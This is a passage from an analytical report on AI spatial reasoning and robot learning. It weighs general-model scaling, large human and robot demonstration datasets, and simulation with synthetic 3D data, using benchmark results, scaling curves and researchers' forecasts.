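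More data helped with every ability, but model size mattered most for perspective-taking. The 2-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models improved along similar curves in measurement, spatial relations and multi-step problems. In perspective-taking, the larger model improved more and surpassed GPT-5. Cai and colleagues suspect that the smaller one lacks the capacity to learn how a scene changes with the viewpoint. They also found some transfer between skills, as training only on matching first-person views with outside views improved the model's performance on mazes. Both results are consistent with the view of general-scaling advocates that skills reinforce one another and larger models learn more from the same data.

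But the curves flatten, with each additional batch of examples improving performance less than the one before. Cai and colleagues doubt that more data alone will bring models to human level. The models appear to be approaching the scaling law's floor for this kind of data and model size. The experiments stop at 8 billion parameters, so they don't test whether the curve for a model a hundred times larger would flatten in the same place.

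The gains carried over weakly to action. Training on the eight million examples raised the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate at controlling a simulated robot arm from 10.4% to 16.6%, or from 20.8% to 33.3% with a more helpful prompt, with no further training for the task. GPT-4o, an older general model not trained on those examples, scored 37.5% and 45.8% with the same two prompts.

### General models against specialists

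SpaceCast-Bench, a Zhejiang University test in which a model answers questions about a room after a change it has not seen, seems to settle the matter in favour of general models. Li and colleagues report that Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best of the 21 models, scored 58.0%, while people scored 87.2%. The best general model with openly available weights scored 39.3%. Six models with special spatial training, of which SenseNova-SI was the best, scored between 25.7% and 29.1%, compared with 25.9% for guessing. In Andon Labs' floor-plan ranking, the specialised Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 also places below most general models.

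Much of this advantage is probably due to size. The specialists are small, at roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, and InternVL3.5-8B, a general model of similar size, scored 30.4%, only about a point more than SenseNova-SI. The required answer format may also have hurt the specialists. One scored zero on questions about which objects would move along with another, where guessing scores 11.3%, probably because it failed to give answers in the required form. In *MultihopSpatial*, Lee and colleagues compared general and specialised models of under 10 billion parameters. The general models led by 4.6 points on the simplest questions and 0.8 on the hardest, but the specialists were better at locating the object they had named.

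So the evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that small models trained on a fixed set of spatial questions become good at those questions but not broadly competent. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on new questions of the SpaceCast-Bench type, drawn from other rooms, and its score rose from 34.0% to 65.7%, above every model they had tested. Its average on six other benchmarks rose by less than five points. With only 6,791 training examples, Lee and colleagues raised the same model's score on their own benchmark from 37.8% to 62.9%, but its gains on five others ranged from 0.2 to 2.8 points. Using their trained model as the starting point for a robot policy also raised success on one set of simulated tasks from 35.8% to 40.0%.

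These experiments both support and weaken the case for general scaling. They suggest that narrow programmes generalise poorly, as supporters of scaling have long argued. They also show that anyone can gain thirty points on a spatial benchmark with a modest amount of the right data. If OpenAI or Google adds such data to its general training mix, its next model will improve, and the improvement will look like a result of scale.

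The camp's claim therefore has a strong version, in which spatial skill appears without anyone collecting data for it, and a weak version, in which one general model will eventually acquire that skill, whatever data its makers have to add. Supporters can reply that customers care only about the weak version. But that version is compatible with almost everything the rival camps propose, including large robot datasets and synthetic 3D scenes, provided that the results end up in the same model.

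Li and colleagues also tested models on SpaceCast-Bench with the room's 3D layout supplied as text. Proprietary models gained 30.7 points on average and open general models gained 10.9, while specialist models lost 3.3. This suggests that general models lack information about where objects are, and that the strongest can already reason about the change once they have it.

Zhang and colleagues at Huawei draw a different lesson from this kind of weakness. They added a second encoder, designed to recover 3D geometry from video frames, to a 7-billion-parameter model and trained the model to write out small maps of where objects lie. It scored 73.9 on VSI-Bench, compared with 68.8 for SenseNova-SI and 79.2 for people. On that benchmark, a purpose-built component therefore did better than a very large set of training examples. A lab building general models could copy the encoder, but that would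 concede that a separate research programme was useful.

### Boris Power's claim and the scarcity of forecasts

Supporters of general scaling made few predictions for 2025 and 2026 that can be checked. Public predictions from OpenAI or Google DeepMind staff that name a spatial task, a date and a threshold are hard to find, so supporters cannot claim much credit for predicting the gains of 2026.

According to Sina's *OpenAI应用研究主管谈空间推理，称Astra已补上人类少数优势* (2026), Boris Power, OpenAI's head of applied research, wrote on 6 September that spatial reasoning had been one of the few areas where people were far ahead of computers, and claimed that Astra had already closed the gap. Daily News' *OpenAI Executive Claims Astra Model Closes Gap in Human Spatial Reasoning* adds that an independent tester had reported perfect scores on spatial tests that earlier language models routinely failed.

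Power's claim was wrong as a general statement. Astra trailed people by about 40 points on Humanity's Sixth Sense and by a smaller margin on Blueprint-Bench 2. The Humanity's Sixth Sense result came out after Power wrote, but Blueprint-Bench 2 had been available since May. Under the squared-error rule, an unhedged claim counts as a probability close to 1, so each test on which people stay ahead adds a penalty of almost one point.

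On a more generous reading, Power was a few weeks early on some tasks, since Gemini 4 Carbon matched the human score for floor plans by late October. Power may also have been thinking mainly of work on a computer screen, where Astra improved most and a flat picture contains everything the model needs.

Some forecasts of a lasting human advantage have also failed. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, its set of unfamiliar puzzle worlds, ARC Prize expected that a model might solve a world but would still need many more moves than a person. Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize has acknowledged that its expectation was wrong.

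### Symbolic rules and continuous physics

A serious objection rests on how Astra solved those worlds. ARC Prize found that Astra turned each one into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking events. One of its notes recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, and that the player was carrying nothing and facing west. In a separate setup that let it run code, Astra wrote a program to find routes through a maze with guards, extended it to cover combat and moving patrols, and compared the program's predictions with what happened in the game.

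This is a world model in the ordinary sense, and Astra built it while playing, without special training in those games. Its success depended on good record-keeping. When only the notes Astra selected were carried forward, its best score was 62.7%, compared with a near-perfect score when the harness preserved its reasoning.

The puzzle worlds suit this method unusually well. They are deterministic, a few symbols describe each situation completely, and a move is either right or wrong. When a plate slides into a dishwasher rack, its position and angle vary continuously, and its path depends on friction and where it first touches the wire. Small errors can also grow. If each contact doubled the error, a plate that started one millimetre off would be 32 millimetres off after five contacts. ARC Prize cautions that its environments do not represent the complexity of the real world.

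Supporters reasonably reply that people already describe continuous physics with symbolic rules. A physics engine is a program, and a model that writes good programs can write or call one. The coding agent's success in *The Flip Test* offers some support. On this view, Astra's ability to build rules should extend to solid objects with clear edges once it can measure them accurately, so the remaining problem is again one of encoders, video and code.

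It carries over less easily to quantities that a camera cannot record, such as the weight of a closed box, which a model has to find out by pushing or lifting. Astra similarly discovered hidden rules in the puzzle worlds by trying moves, and it needed remarkably few. But in a kitchen, each trial takes real time, and a bad one can break a plate.

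## The case for large robot and human-demonstration datasets

Supporters of large robot datasets want people to perform and record most of those physical trials beforehand, so that a new robot can start from millions of examples of careful handling. They argue that web pages and videos show an enormous range of objects but contain almost no record of how hard someone gripped a wet glass, where their fingers touched it, or how they corrected a slip. If physical skill depends on such details, robots will need recordings of physical work on roughly the scale of the text used to train language models.

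Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) describe the data problem clearly in *Teach and Grow*, though they propose a way to avoid collecting more robot data. Language models could learn from text, code and web pages that people had already produced for other reasons, but someone must run a robot or a simulator to record what a robot saw, what it did and what happened next. Robots must also handle combinations of physical conditions. Ten kinds of object in ten positions under ten camera angles make 1,000 combinations, and practising each condition separately does not cover them.

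No dataset could include every combination, so the camp needs robots to combine what they have learned in new ways. Sergey Levine, a professor at UC Berkeley and co-founder of the robot-model company Physical Intelligence, gave an example in a September 2025 interview with Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. A laundry-folding robot accidentally picked up two T-shirts from a bin, began folding one, and threw the other back when it got in the way. The company had not planned for this, and the robot did the same whenever someone dropped an extra item on the table. Levine expects more such behaviour once the training data covers enough different actions.

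### How a language model becomes a robot policy

Google's RT-2, announced in July 2023, was based on PaLM-E, a multimodal model that generated instructions such as "move the blue block to the left" from a camera image. A smaller model then turned each instruction into movement. As Lee (2026) explains in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, the RT-2 team dropped the smaller model and trained PaLM-E to generate the movements itself. Given an image and a request, RT-2 generates a short string of numbers. Three set the gripper's target position, three set its angle, and one sets how far it opens. The arm moves a few inches, the camera takes a new picture, and the model generates new numbers. A simple task can take dozens of rounds.

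To teach RT-2 this format, Google's staff steered 13 robots in three test kitchens for 17 months, recording an average of about 20 demonstrations per robot per day. Much of RT-2's other knowledge came from the pretrained model. For example, the robot moved a can of Coke to a photograph of Taylor Swift when researchers asked it to, although Swift did not appear in the robot data.

Writing movements as text becomes slow on more complex robots. *Mind to Hand* (2025), from the robot maker Astribot, explains that the usual method divides the range of each movement value into 256 steps and writes one token for each value at each moment. A two-armed robot with 16 movement values would need 800 tokens to plan one short movement of 50 moments. The steps are also coarse, each covering about 4 millimetres over a range of one metre.

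Many newer VLAs therefore add an action expert, a smaller network that produces all the movement values together as continuous numbers. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, describe a common way to train one, called flow matching. It takes a recorded movement A, such as the next 50 positions of two arms, and some random noise ε, and blends them:

A_s = s·A + (1 − s)·ε

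The blend is pure noise when s is 0 and the recorded movement when s is 1. The action expert receives the blend, the camera images and the instruction, and learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the recorded movement. To control a robot, it starts from fresh noise and takes a few steps in the direction it predicts. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the electronics company Xiaomi, uses five steps.

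Developers usually keep some ordinary questions about images in the training mix so that the model retains its general knowledge while it learns to move. They finish by training on recordings from the robots that will do the work. Most of this training is imitation, which scores the policy on how closely it matches what a person did, whether or not its own movements would have finished the task.

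### Four sources of recordings

*Physical AI*, the Shanghai AI Laboratory monograph, compares the main ways of collecting data. The figures in the last column come from separate projects with different tasks.

| Source | What it captures | What it misses | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Camera views and the robot's exact movements | Much of the operator's sense of touch | 50 people at 13 institutions recorded 76,000 demonstrations in a year |
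| Handheld grippers | Camera views and the gripper's path | The arm's joints and, usually, forces | Three people recorded 1,400 demonstrations in 12 person-hours |
| First-person human video | Hands, objects and varied surroundings | Robot commands and forces | One hour gave 1,400 demonstrations, against 135 by teleoperation |
| Robots' own practice | Real commands, successes and failures | A reliable judge of success on many tasks | Up to 14 robots made 800,000 grasp attempts |

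Cheaper recordings usually resemble the robot's own experience less, but good design can reduce the difference. In the first-person video project, the researchers built a robot to resemble a person and gave both the same sensors. An extra hour of human video then improved the policy more than an extra hour of robot data.

Practice works best on tasks where a robot can detect whether it succeeded, such as grasping. On other tasks, people or other models have to evaluate the result. Adding robots also brings less than proportional gains. In one experiment, four robots that shared their experience reached 80% success in 72 minutes, about 2.4 times as fast as a single robot, which took 174 minutes.

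The largest recent datasets come from grippers that people hold or wear, which weakens the argument that such datasets supply the forces missing from internet data. Xiaomi uses handheld grippers. Generalist AI, a Californian start-up, uses "data hands", wearable pincers that capture small movements and images while people do manual work, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. Unless such a device also has force sensors, it records how a hand moved to correct a slip but not the pressure that stopped it. These datasets therefore supply the missing motions and corrections much better than the missing forces. RH20T, a public dataset that does include force and touch, has about 110,000 recordings, which would total under 2,000 hours if each lasted a minute.

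### What the scaling curves show

In November 2025, Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported results from more than 270,000 hours of recordings made in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. After further training on a particular set of tasks, the model's error in predicting the next recorded movement fell along a power law as the amount of pretraining data grew. Models with about one billion parameters stopped improving, while those with seven billion or more continued to improve, so tests of small models alone would have missed the benefit of more data.

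Generalist AI described its dataset under the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data", but its own curve shows that more data was still improving the larger models, which suggests that data remained a limit. The heading is more fairly read as a claim that the company now knows how to collect the data it needs. By April 2026 it had collected half a million hours and had a new model, GEN-1. The Robot Report relays the company's claims that GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time on tasks where earlier models managed 64%, worked about three times faster, and needed only one hour of robot data per task. Generalist AI acknowledges that GEN-1 "does not solve all tasks". Outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from the extra data, because the company had also redesigned the whole model in the meantime.

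Wu and colleagues, at the Chinese company Robbyant, measured task completion instead of prediction error. They trained LingBot-VLA on amounts of teleoperation data ranging from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, collected from nine kinds of two-armed robot, then tested it on 25 real tasks. The success rate rose with more training data on each of the three robots they tested, with no sign of flattening at 20,000 hours.

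But success rates were low. Across all 100 tabletop tasks, with 15 attempts per task on each robot, LingBot-VLA succeeded 17% of the time, even though Wu and colleagues had given it 130 demonstrations of each task. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 succeeded 13% of the time. LingBot-VLA typically got about a third of the way through a task before it failed. In a simulator, after training on demonstrations made there, it succeeded 89% of the time. The steady rise is encouraging for those who favor large datasets, but success rates this low could keep rising for a long time before the robot becomes useful.

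*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* provides the best data for extrapolation. The finished model was trained on more than 100,000 hours of gripper recordings, but the scaling tests stopped at about 20,000 hours because of computing costs. Each version tested then received the same further training on robot data and attempted four household tasks, such as putting away shoes, in places it had never seen. The success rate was 26% without the gripper recordings, 53% with 2,500 hours and 75% with 20,000.

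Expressed as failure rates, these results closely fit the scaling law from the start of the report, with an exponent of about 0.3 and a floor of zero. The failure rate halves each time the data grows tenfold. The last three rows below extend that curve.

| Hours of gripper recordings | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2,500 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 31% |
| 20,000 | 25% |
| 100,000 | 15% if the curve continues |
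| 1 million | 8% if the curve continues |
| 900 million | 1% if the curve continues |

Three data points on four tasks are too few to establish a scaling law, and if the failure rate has even a small floor, the last row is out of reach. Still, the table shows why progress towards a reliable robot could be slow even if the curve is promising. Cutting failures from 25% to 15% takes five times the data, and cutting them from 8% to 1% takes almost a thousand times as much.

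Xiaomi's team concluded that data had become the main bottleneck, because extra data reduced prediction error more than extra parameters did. Task success rates support this less clearly. Eight times the data raised success by 22 points, from 53% to 75%, while four times the parameters, from 2.6 billion to 10.5 billion, raised it by 18 points, from 61% to 79%. Each doubling of parameters therefore helped slightly more than each doubling of data, adding about 9 points on average compared with 7.

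*UniWAM* (2026) tests whether ordinary human video can substitute for robot data in training a world-action model, which predicts future observations and actions together. The team trained versions on 250 to 5,000 hours of robot data, with or without a similar amount of first-person human video. Adding the video made the policy worse when there was little data, but better with 1,000 hours or more. The team suggests that a small dataset mainly exposes the model to the differences between hands and grippers, while a large one lets it learn what they have in common.

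Pretraining on robot data raised average success from 46% to 68%, and adding about 5,000 hours of human video brought a modest further gain, to 71%. The team ran all these trials in a simulator, and about a third of the hours it counted as robot data were also simulated.

*UniWAM* also fits a curve to the model's prediction error, where D is the total number of hours of robot and human data:

L(D) ≈ 0.03205 − 0.00302·ln(D)

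The curve matches the measurements almost perfectly, but it reaches zero at about 41,000 hours and then turns negative, which is impossible for a squared error. The true curve must therefore bend before it reaches the amount of data that Xiaomi and Generalist AI already have. A close fit up to 10,000 hours cannot show whether the error levels off beyond that point.

### Hours, variety and completed tasks

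*Physical AI* lists three assumptions that researchers borrow when they apply scaling laws from language models to robots: every unit of data is equally informative, computing is the only cost, and lower error means a better model. All three fit robot data poorly. Operators, robots and the time to reset a scene all cost money, and much of a robot dataset nearly repeats itself.

Levine made the same point about repetition to Patel, noting that each moment of a robot recording closely resembles the one before. Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem. Suppose n recordings come in groups of m from the same place, and ρ (rho) measures how alike the recordings from one place are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Together they carry about as much information as this many independent recordings:

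n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

If the correlation ρ between demonstrations from the same kitchen is 0.2, a thousand demonstrations from ten kitchens are worth about 48 independent ones, while a thousand from a hundred kitchens are worth about 357. The formula applies to estimating averages, so it is only a rough guide to training a neural network, but experiments have also found that variety helps. In tests with handheld grippers, performance in new places improved roughly as a power law in the number of environments and objects in the training data, while extra demonstrations in a familiar environment soon stopped helping.

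This finding is encouraging for anyone who collects data carefully. In the study that reported it, four people collected enough data in one afternoon to train policies that succeeded about 90% of the time on two tasks in unfamiliar surroundings. Variety can also come from other robots. In the first stage of training π0.5, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots working in homes, yet the finished model could control such robots in homes it had never seen. Totals such as 270,000 hours are less informative than they look because they don't measure how many different rooms, objects and tasks were recorded.

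Prediction error is also only a rough guide to how many tasks a robot will complete, because a small error can put the robot in a situation that nobody demonstrated, where its next error is likely to be larger. In one widely used set of simulated tasks, the copy of a policy saved when prediction error was lowest completed significantly fewer tasks than the best copy saved during training. Across much larger changes in data and computing, prediction error and task performance have tended to improve together, as they did for Xiaomi and in a study of 500,000 hours of driving. Prediction error therefore seems reasonable for forecasting whether ten times more data will help, though poor for judging whether a particular robot is ready for work.

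Blind trials provide stronger evidence. Toyota Research Institute had testers evaluate its robot policies without knowing which policy they were testing, and found that a model with broad pretraining needed three to five times less data to learn a new task. Without further training on the task, the same model gave mixed results. The best-supported benefit of large datasets so far is that they reduce the data needed to teach a robot each new skill.

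Fine work may follow a much harsher curve. In a simulation study of precise tasks, the number of demonstrations N needed for a fixed success rate followed

log N = m / (P − c) + n

where P is the error the task tolerates, c is the finest precision the system can reach, and m and n are fitted constants. As P approaches c, the number grows without limit. For illustration, take logarithms to base 10 and set m to 1 millimetre. Shrinking the margin between P and c from 1 millimetre to half a millimetre then multiplies the demonstrations needed by ten, and halving the margin again multiplies them by another hundred. Adding a wrist camera or a more skilled demonstrator lowered c, which no quantity of the original recordings could do.

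### Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap

In August 2025, UC Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg quantified the shortage of robot training data in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*. He used an estimate by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the words and images used to train large vision-language models. (Reading 240 words a minute without sleep for that long would cover some 13 trillion words, roughly what a large language model trains on.) The largest teleoperation dataset then reported held about one year of recordings, so at that rate, collecting a comparable robot dataset would take 100,000 years.

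As a forecast, this failed almost at once, because the rate of collection rose. Three months later Generalist AI reported 270,000 hours, or 31 years of continuous recording, and by April 2026 it had 57 years. *UniWAM* cites an August 2026 announcement by another company, Dyna Robotics, with a scaling law for a million hours, or 114 years, in its title. Most of Generalist AI's recordings come from people wearing pincers rather than robots, so they are not quite the data Goldberg was counting.

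Current datasets are still far short of 100,000 years, or 876 million hours. By coincidence, that is almost the amount at which Xiaomi's curve would reach 1% failures. If Generalist AI could keep expanding its dataset at the pace between its two announcements, it would reach that size in about five years. The recordings would take more than 400,000 person-years of full-time work and, at an assumed $10 an hour, cost about $9 billion. A few of the largest technology companies could pay that, but they might have more trouble finding enough new kinds of work to record.

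Levine measured the gap differently and got a much smaller one. Physical Intelligence's robot data was between ten and a hundred times smaller than the datasets used to train multimodal models. Levine added that nobody knows how much data a capable robot needs, and preferred to ask how much it takes to build a robot useful enough to collect more data while it works. A VLA also gets much of its knowledge from pretraining, so robot datasets may not have to be as large as internet datasets. This seems the best reply to Goldberg, though pretraining helps more with recognising a glass than with holding one.

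Goldberg accepts that data will eventually produce general-purpose robots and disputes only the timing. Goldberg's proposed shortcut is to combine learned models with conventional engineering, such as explicit motion planning, so that robots become reliable enough to use commercially and can collect data as they work. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, sells parcel-sorting robots built this way. The robots gathered 22 years of data in four years, far more than the largest teleoperation dataset of the time, though from a narrow range of tasks. The Robot Report describes a heated debate among roboticists over whether to rely on more data or on engineering, but Ambi's example suggests that engineering can help produce the data.

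### Levine's estimates for household robots

Levine gave Patel two dated estimates in September 2025. In one, he hoped that within one or two years a robot would be doing something useful for real people, competently enough that they wanted it done, though he added that "it's hard to say". That period runs until September 2027, so the estimate has not yet failed. As worded, it is too easy to satisfy, because Ambi's machines had already sorted more than 100 million parcels. A stricter version would require a robot with a general-purpose model to do paid work without someone steering it. GEN-1's 99% success on selected tasks in company tests makes that more plausible, but doesn't show that it has done paid work.

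Levine's other estimate was a median of five years for a robot that can run a house by itself, which means an even chance by September 2030. Under the squared-error rule, a probability of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so the outcome can't count much for or against this estimate alone. Patel had also asked for the 25th and 75th percentiles, which would have made the forecast easier to judge, but Levine did not give them.

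If the chance of success were the same every year, a five-year median would imply only about a 16% chance by December 2026, so the lack of such a robot today is weak evidence against Levine's forecast. The gap between current results and the robot Levine described is stronger evidence. LingBot-VLA's 17% came from tabletop tasks with a three-minute limit, whereas Levine described a robot that cooks, shops and does the laundry for six months or a year on one set of instructions.

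Even at GEN-1's reported 99% success rate, a household robot that did 50 small jobs a day would fail at one of them every two days on average. Levine expects people to help with such mistakes and robots to learn from the corrections, so the 2030 estimate depends partly on how many failures the first owners will tolerate.

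## The case for simulators and synthetic 3D data

Supporters of simulation want robots to make most of those mistakes in software, where a dropped glass doesn't break and the program can put it back on the table at once. The Decoder's *Nvidia wants to turn the data problem in robotics* describes this as chip maker NVIDIA's strategy. Real recordings of robots are scarce and expensive, but simulated ones are "theoretically limitless", so a company can buy processors instead of paying operators. NVIDIA sells the processors, so it has a strong interest in this solution.

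The approach covers three different techniques: writing questions for multimodal models from 3D scenes, training robot policies in a physics engine, and training a network to generate a simulated world.

### Questions with computed answers

A program that builds a 3D room stores the exact position, size and orientation of everything in it. It can use the same numbers to draw a picture and calculate the answers to questions about that picture, so nobody has to label anything.

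Suppose the question is whether a lamp is to the left or right of someone who stands at the sofa and faces the window. If the sofa, window and lamp are at points A, B and C on the floor plan, the program calculates

s = (B_x − A_x)(C_y − A_y) − (B_y − A_y)(C_x − A_x)

The lamp is on the left if s is positive and on the right if s is negative. With the sofa at (0, 0), the window at (0, 3) and the lamp at (2, 1), s is −6, so the lamp is on the right. For questions about fit, the program can put the object in the gap and check for overlaps. It could also push the simulated books upright and then answer the bookshelf question that GPT-6 Astra got wrong.

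*Physical AI* describes SceneSmith, a system of AI agents that furnishes rooms with about 71 objects each. Choosing three objects in order from one room gives about 343,000 versions of the lamp question. Most would be nearly redundant, like repeated demonstrations from one kitchen, so the number of different rooms matters more than the number of questions per room.

Questions computed from a 3D room can also have correct answers even when the room is physically impossible. When GPT-6 Astra rebuilt scanned interiors, 24 pairs of furniture pieces intersected, while a specialised system produced no intersections.

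*Physical AI* reports a controlled test of generated scenes using Holodeck, which uses GPT-4 to choose a room's contents and a solver to arrange them. Training on Holodeck's rooms raised a navigation agent's success rate in unfamiliar kinds of room from 4.1% to 20.4%. When a simpler procedure arranged the same objects, the rate was 17.0%, so most of the gain did not depend on GPT-4's input on object placement.

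For vision-language models, the closest evidence comes from the SpaceCast-Bench training experiment, which used real rooms. The resulting skill transferred only weakly to other benchmarks. Generated rooms would make such training cheaper but would not necessarily improve that transfer.

### Practice under randomised physics

In a physics engine, a policy can learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. In *InsertAnything*, Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026) used it to teach a robot arm to fit pegs into holes. At each step, the policy receives the position of the fingertips relative to the hole, their speed and the force on them, and outputs a small movement. The engine calculates what the peg touches, and a reward formula scores the result. Over many attempts, the training algorithm raises the probability of movements that scored better than expected. A second network, used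 only in training, estimates how well each attempt is going and can use information that a real robot lacks, such as the exact friction.

The reward formula had to be designed with care, and extra processors would not have removed that need. An existing formula based on the peg's distance from its final position encouraged the policy to push down before the peg was lined up, and success stayed near zero unless training began with a shallower target. Ma and colleagues instead increased the reward for downward progress as alignment improved, and success in simulation reached 98.2%.

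A policy that has practised in only one simulated world may depend on details that are wrong. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, in which engineers vary the simulated physics from one attempt to the next and train the policy to do well on average:

maximise over θ: E_{ξ∼p} [ J(π_θ ; ξ) ]

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy π_θ, ξ is one version of the physics, p is the distribution engineers draw ξ from, and J is the policy's expected score in that version. Ma and colleagues varied the friction and the stiffness of the arm's response. They also gave the policy a slightly wrong position for the hole, rescaled the force readings, and switched them off in some attempts.

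In 2019, OpenAI taught a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube using an automatic version of this method, which widened each range as the policy improved. The real hand succeeded in 6 of 10 trials on cubes that needed 15 turns and in 2 of 10 on the hardest cubes. Even these results required months of large-scale training and a cube with sensors inside.

Randomisation addresses only part of the sim-to-real gap. *Physical AI* traces the gap to four sources: wrong physics, unrealistic sensor readings, situations missing from training, and a faulty definition of success. Varying the friction, for example, will not help if the simulator counts a plug as inserted when it would fall out of a real socket.

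### Why walking transferred before handling

Legged robots are the strongest evidence for simulation. Walking policies trained entirely in simulation now routinely work on real robots without further training. Newer simulators run thousands of robots at once on one graphics processor, so engineers can train a walking policy for a four-legged robot in minutes.

Walking mostly involves rigid feet meeting the ground, which physics engines model fairly well. The robot's motors are harder to model, but engineers can measure how they respond, train a small network to imitate them, and reuse that network whenever they simulate the robot walking. A robot that handles objects faces a new weight, shape and surface with almost every object. It also depends more on camera images, which are another source of mismatch between simulation and reality.

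Walking robots can also recover from many of their mistakes. A result from the theory of learning from demonstrations shows why this matters. If a policy trains on the situations it actually gets into, its expected extra cost over T steps is at most roughly

u · T · ε

where ε is its chance of error at each step and u is the most that one error can cost if an expert takes over afterwards. After a clumsy step, the next step can often restore balance, so u is small. After a robot drops a plate, even an expert cannot finish the job, and u can be as large as T. With ε = 0.001, T = 500 and a maximum cost of 1 per step, the limit is 2.5 when u is 5 and 250 when u is 500. These are upper limits, but they show how two policies with the same error rate could have very different results.

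Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling* (2026) reports that the Tiangong robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds at the second World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, compared with Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. A team using the related Tiangong Ultra ran 1,500 metres in 2 minutes 21.63 seconds, more than a minute faster than the human record. Gasgoo credits better hardware and motion control but does not describe how the winners were trained. Simulation probably played a part, since it is standard for training legged robots, but the results can't show how much of the speed came from simulated practice and how much from stronger motors.

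That same month, Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, said the "ChatGPT moment" for robots was at least two to three years away and could take a decade. Wang did not define the moment, and almost nothing except a breakthrough before August 2028 could prove the forecast wrong in the near term.

### New results on contact

Handling has started to catch up in at least one area, the assembly of rigid parts. Ma and colleagues moved their policies to a real arm without further training and tested them on holes only 0.02 millimetres wider than the peg. The policies succeeded in 75 of 80 attempts across four shapes, compared with 45 for policies trained without force readings. A single policy trained only on a simulated hexagonal peg succeeded in 95.0% of attempts at eight real insertion tasks that were not part of its training. These results are strong evidence that skills involving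 close contact can transfer from simulation.

The conditions were favourable, though. The gripper already held the part and always pointed straight down, and someone had guided the arm by hand to record where the hole was.

*Play2Perfect* (2026) tested a robot hand trained in simulation on a more complete job, which was to pick up a part, turn it, carry it and insert it. The hand succeeded in 10 of 10 real attempts with a clearance of 10 millimetres, 9 of 10 with 2 millimetres and 6 of 10 with 0.5 millimetres, which is still 25 times looser than Ma and colleagues' tightest hole. Across three assembly tasks, the 18 failures included eight drops and four cases in which the system lost track of the object's position. The comparison is rough because the robots and parts differed, but training in simulation seems to work better for the final insertion than for the whole job.

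### Multiplying human demonstrations

Simulators can also turn a few human demonstrations into many. *GR00T N1* (2025), which introduced NVIDIA's model for humanoid robots, describes how operators recorded a few dozen demonstrations of moving objects between containers. Software then cut the demonstrations into pieces tied to particular objects, adjusted the pieces to new positions and rejoined them. This produced 10,000 new demonstrations for each of 54 pairs of containers, or 540,000 in total.

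NVIDIA's *Building a Synthetic Motion Generation Pipeline for Humanoid Robot Learning* (2025) gives a higher total of 780,000 synthetic trajectories. They took 11 hours to generate and are equivalent to 6,500 hours of human demonstration. Adding the synthetic data to real data improved GR00T N1's performance by 40% over real data alone. NVIDIA does not name the tasks behind that figure or say whether the 40% is relative. If the gain is relative, a robot that succeeded half the time would succeed 70% of the time.

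The size of the gain is plausible, because a separate study that *Physical AI* cites found an average improvement of 38% on a robot arm and a humanoid. A third study, of robots pushing objects, found that simulated data raised success two- to sevenfold when real data were scarce, but the benefit then levelled off unless the researchers also collected more real data. Accurate physics mattered more than realistic images.

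InternData-A1 is stronger evidence that simulation can replace real recordings. A model with the same design as Physical Intelligence's π0, pretrained only on 630,000 simulated demonstrations, matched the original, which had learned largely from real robots. The tests included real-world and dexterous tasks. Companies such as Generalist AI have since collected far larger real datasets, and this comparison does not show whether simulation can match those.

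Using more computing to multiply human demonstrations does not add new strategies, because the software only recombines what the operators did. Nor does it give the policy many examples of recovering from a mistake, because the software normally discards failed attempts.

Synthetic data can also be expensive. Generating 827 hours of robot footage with a video model for GR00T N1 took about 105,000 processor-hours. At an assumed $1 per processor-hour, that is $127 for each hour of video, several times what an operator might earn in that time. The approach still saved time, according to NVIDIA's *Enhance Robot Learning with Synthetic Trajectory Data Generated by World Foundation Models*. Developing the next version, GR00T N1.5, took 36 hours, compared with nearly three months if people had collected the data.

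### Marble and Genie 4

Newer generators produce whole places to explore. Marble, from Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, turns text, a photograph or a video into a 3D scene made of small coloured blobs called Gaussian splats, along with a surface for detecting collisions. Engineers can load the scene into a physics engine, but the surface is one fixed piece, so a robot cannot open a cupboard or take a cup off a shelf. They have to add the robot and every movable object from other libraries, so Marble mainly saves them the work of building scenery.

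Google DeepMind's Genie 4, released to selected testers in October 2026, generates both scenery and the consequences of events. It shows objects colliding, water flowing and cloth moving in the wind, and a user can change the weather or add a person while the scene runs. Unlike a physics engine, Genie has no explicit list of objects or friction values that an engineer could inspect, correct or randomise.

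*Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in Genie 3. Google DeepMind gives a limit of around a minute of continuous interaction and warns that objects can drift or change. Few household jobs would fit within either limit.

In an early robotics experiment, Gemini 4 Argon planned a task and passed the steps to Genie 4 as captions while the scene ran. Google DeepMind calls this "an infinite playground for robotics simulations" but reports no success rates and no case of a real robot learning a skill there. Captions also leave out the precise movements that a policy has to learn. Another reason for caution is that video models earlier failed to tell which box would tip off a table.

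Video generators have already helped robots in narrower ways. In the DreamGen project, researchers adapted a video model to one humanoid robot, generated clips of it doing new tasks, and used another network to infer the robot's movements from the clips. The robot learned 22 new behaviours, although its operators had demonstrated only one kind of task. The method still needed real recordings of that robot, but far fewer than teaching each behaviour by hand would have.

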